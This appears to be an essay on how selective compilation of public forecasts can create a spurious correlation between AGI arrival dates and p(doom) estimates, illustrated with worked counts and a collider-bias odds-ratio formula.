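Compilers can bias a list of dates by recording only one side of a disagreement. Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, bet the futurist Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test, by convincingly passing for a human in conversation, by 2029. The early MIRI dataset recorded Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction, but not Kapor's. In another case, members of a group were apparently asked whether AI would arrive within 70 years, much later or never. The dataset listed several "within 70 years" answers as estimates of 70 years and left out the other answers, so these dates depended more on the question than on the group's opinions. AI Impacts has since at least partly corrected this.

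Some compilers notice the problem and try to compensate. One researcher who reviewed forecasts of transformative AI in 2024 started with well-known people and found that her sample leaned heavily in one direction. She suspected that, as a newcomer to AI safety, she had mostly heard of people who were worried about AI arriving soon. So she looked for skeptics and added the economist Robin Hanson. When a commenter found it strange to see him beside leading AI researchers, she replied that his numbers were especially useful because many skeptics don't give any.

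Jessica Taylor had added Hanson to her 2023 collection for much the same reason. Two compilers looked for a skeptic and both found Hanson, which suggests that few skeptics offer usable numbers. Deliberately adding skeptics gives readers a better idea of the range of opinion, but it makes a correlation depend on how many the compiler adds, as Yann LeCun's effect on the joined table shows.

### How selection alone creates a correlation

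*Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* gives the example of a university that admits people with high academic ability, high sporting ability or both. A student who is bad at sport must be good at academic work, or the university would have turned them down. The two abilities are therefore negatively correlated among students, even if they are unrelated among applicants.

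Expecting AGI soon and expecting doom could each give a person a reason to speak publicly. Suppose 400 people are divided equally among the four combinations of an early or late AGI date and a high or low p(doom), so that the two opinions are unrelated. The table shows the correlation a compiler would find if a list included different numbers of people from each group.

| Who appears in the list | Soon, high | Soon, low | Late, high | Late, low | Correlation between "soon" and "high" |
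|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Few unworried people with late dates | 80 | 40 | 40 | 5 | −0.22 |
| Few unworried people with any date | 80 | 10 | 40 | 5 | 0 |
| Mostly two opposing camps | 80 | 10 | 10 | 60 | +0.75 |

If a, b, c and d are the four counts in a row, from left to right, the correlation is:

(ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

For 80, 40, 40 and 5, this gives (400 − 1,600) / √(120 × 45 × 120 × 45), or −0.22. The calculation uses "soon" instead of a year, so a positive value would support the common belief, and −0.22 goes against it. Most people who expect AGI late and still speak do so because they are worried. In this list, 40 of the 45 people with late dates (89%) have a high p(doom), compared with 80 of the 120 with early dates (67%).

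Interviewers can produce the opposite result. To get a lively debate, they may prefer guests who think AGI is near and deadly or distant and harmless. If 80 people from the first camp and 60 from the second appear, but only 10 from each mixed group, the correlation among guests is +0.75. This would look like strong evidence for the common belief, even though the two opinions are unrelated among all 400 people.

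Silent executives could hide the effect of silent skeptics on the correlation. Suppose that unworried people who expect AGI soon rarely give a number, as Lovely's collection suggests some executives may do. If only 10 of them appear in the list instead of 40, the correlation goes from −0.22 to exactly zero. The list would then give the right correlation by accident, even though it included 80% of one group and 5% of another.

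Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, give a general rule for when this happens. Let X be 1 for someone who expects AGI soon and 0 otherwise, and let Y be 1 for someone with a high p(doom) and 0 otherwise. The chance that a person appears in the list can be written as:

log P(appears) = δ₀ + δ₁X + δ₂Y + δ₃XY

The odds ratio, ad/bc, measures the association between the two opinions and equals 1 when they are unrelated. The list's odds ratio is the whole population's odds ratio multiplied by e^δ₃. The invented population has an odds ratio of 1, so any association in the list comes from selection alone. The list's odds ratio is 0.25 when few unworried people with late dates appear and 48 when the two camps dominate.

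If δ₃ is zero, selection doesn't change the odds ratio, however strongly each opinion affects a person's chance of appearing. This would be the case if 20 unworried people with late dates spoke instead of 5, making the counts 80, 40, 40 and 20. Each opinion would double a person's chance of speaking, and two-thirds of the speakers would expect AGI soon, although only half the population does. The correlation would still be zero. A list can therefore misrepresent how common opinions are while still showing correctly how they are related. This depends on the two effects multiplying. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017), in *Collider scope*, warn against the common assumption that selection distorts averages but has little effect on associations.

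Even a careful survey can get fewer responses from people with particular views on AGI dates and risk. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as researchers in general. They also expected human-level AI earlier and gave a higher median risk. With response rates this similar, the distortion was probably small. The chance of appearing in a public list must differ far more than this between a frequent podcast guest and a typical researcher.

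The joined table looks most like the example with few unworried people who have late dates. Of its nine people, two have a date before 2030 and a p(doom) of at least 50%, four have an early date and a lower p(doom), three have a later date and a high p(doom), and none have a later date and a low p(doom). The correlation between having a date before 2030 and having a p(doom) of at least 50% is −0.63. This agrees with the +0.62 for AGI dates, which has the opposite sign because it treats later dates as higher values.

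However, most people wouldn't call 2030 late. If "late" means after 2035, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, Benjamin Mann, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun join the nine, all thirteen except LeCun expect AGI soon. Of those twelve, six have a high p(doom) and six a low one. The correlation is then +0.27, which favors the common belief but depends entirely on LeCun.

The lists alone can't show whether selection produced these results. Counts of 80, 40, 40 and 5 could come from 400 people whose opinions are unrelated but who speak at different rates. They could also come from groups of 160, 80, 80 and 10 people if half of each group spoke, in which case the −0.22 would reflect a real relationship. To distinguish between these explanations, a compiler would need to know how many people in each group stayed silent.

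Selection can also affect a survey before anyone receives an invitation. A commenter on the results of the February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders pointed out that people who think AGI is far away have less reason to become safety leaders. Another commenter noted that half of the safety leaders' median dates fell between about 2032 and 2037, while half of those in AI Impacts' 2023 survey fell between about 2045 and some time after 2120.
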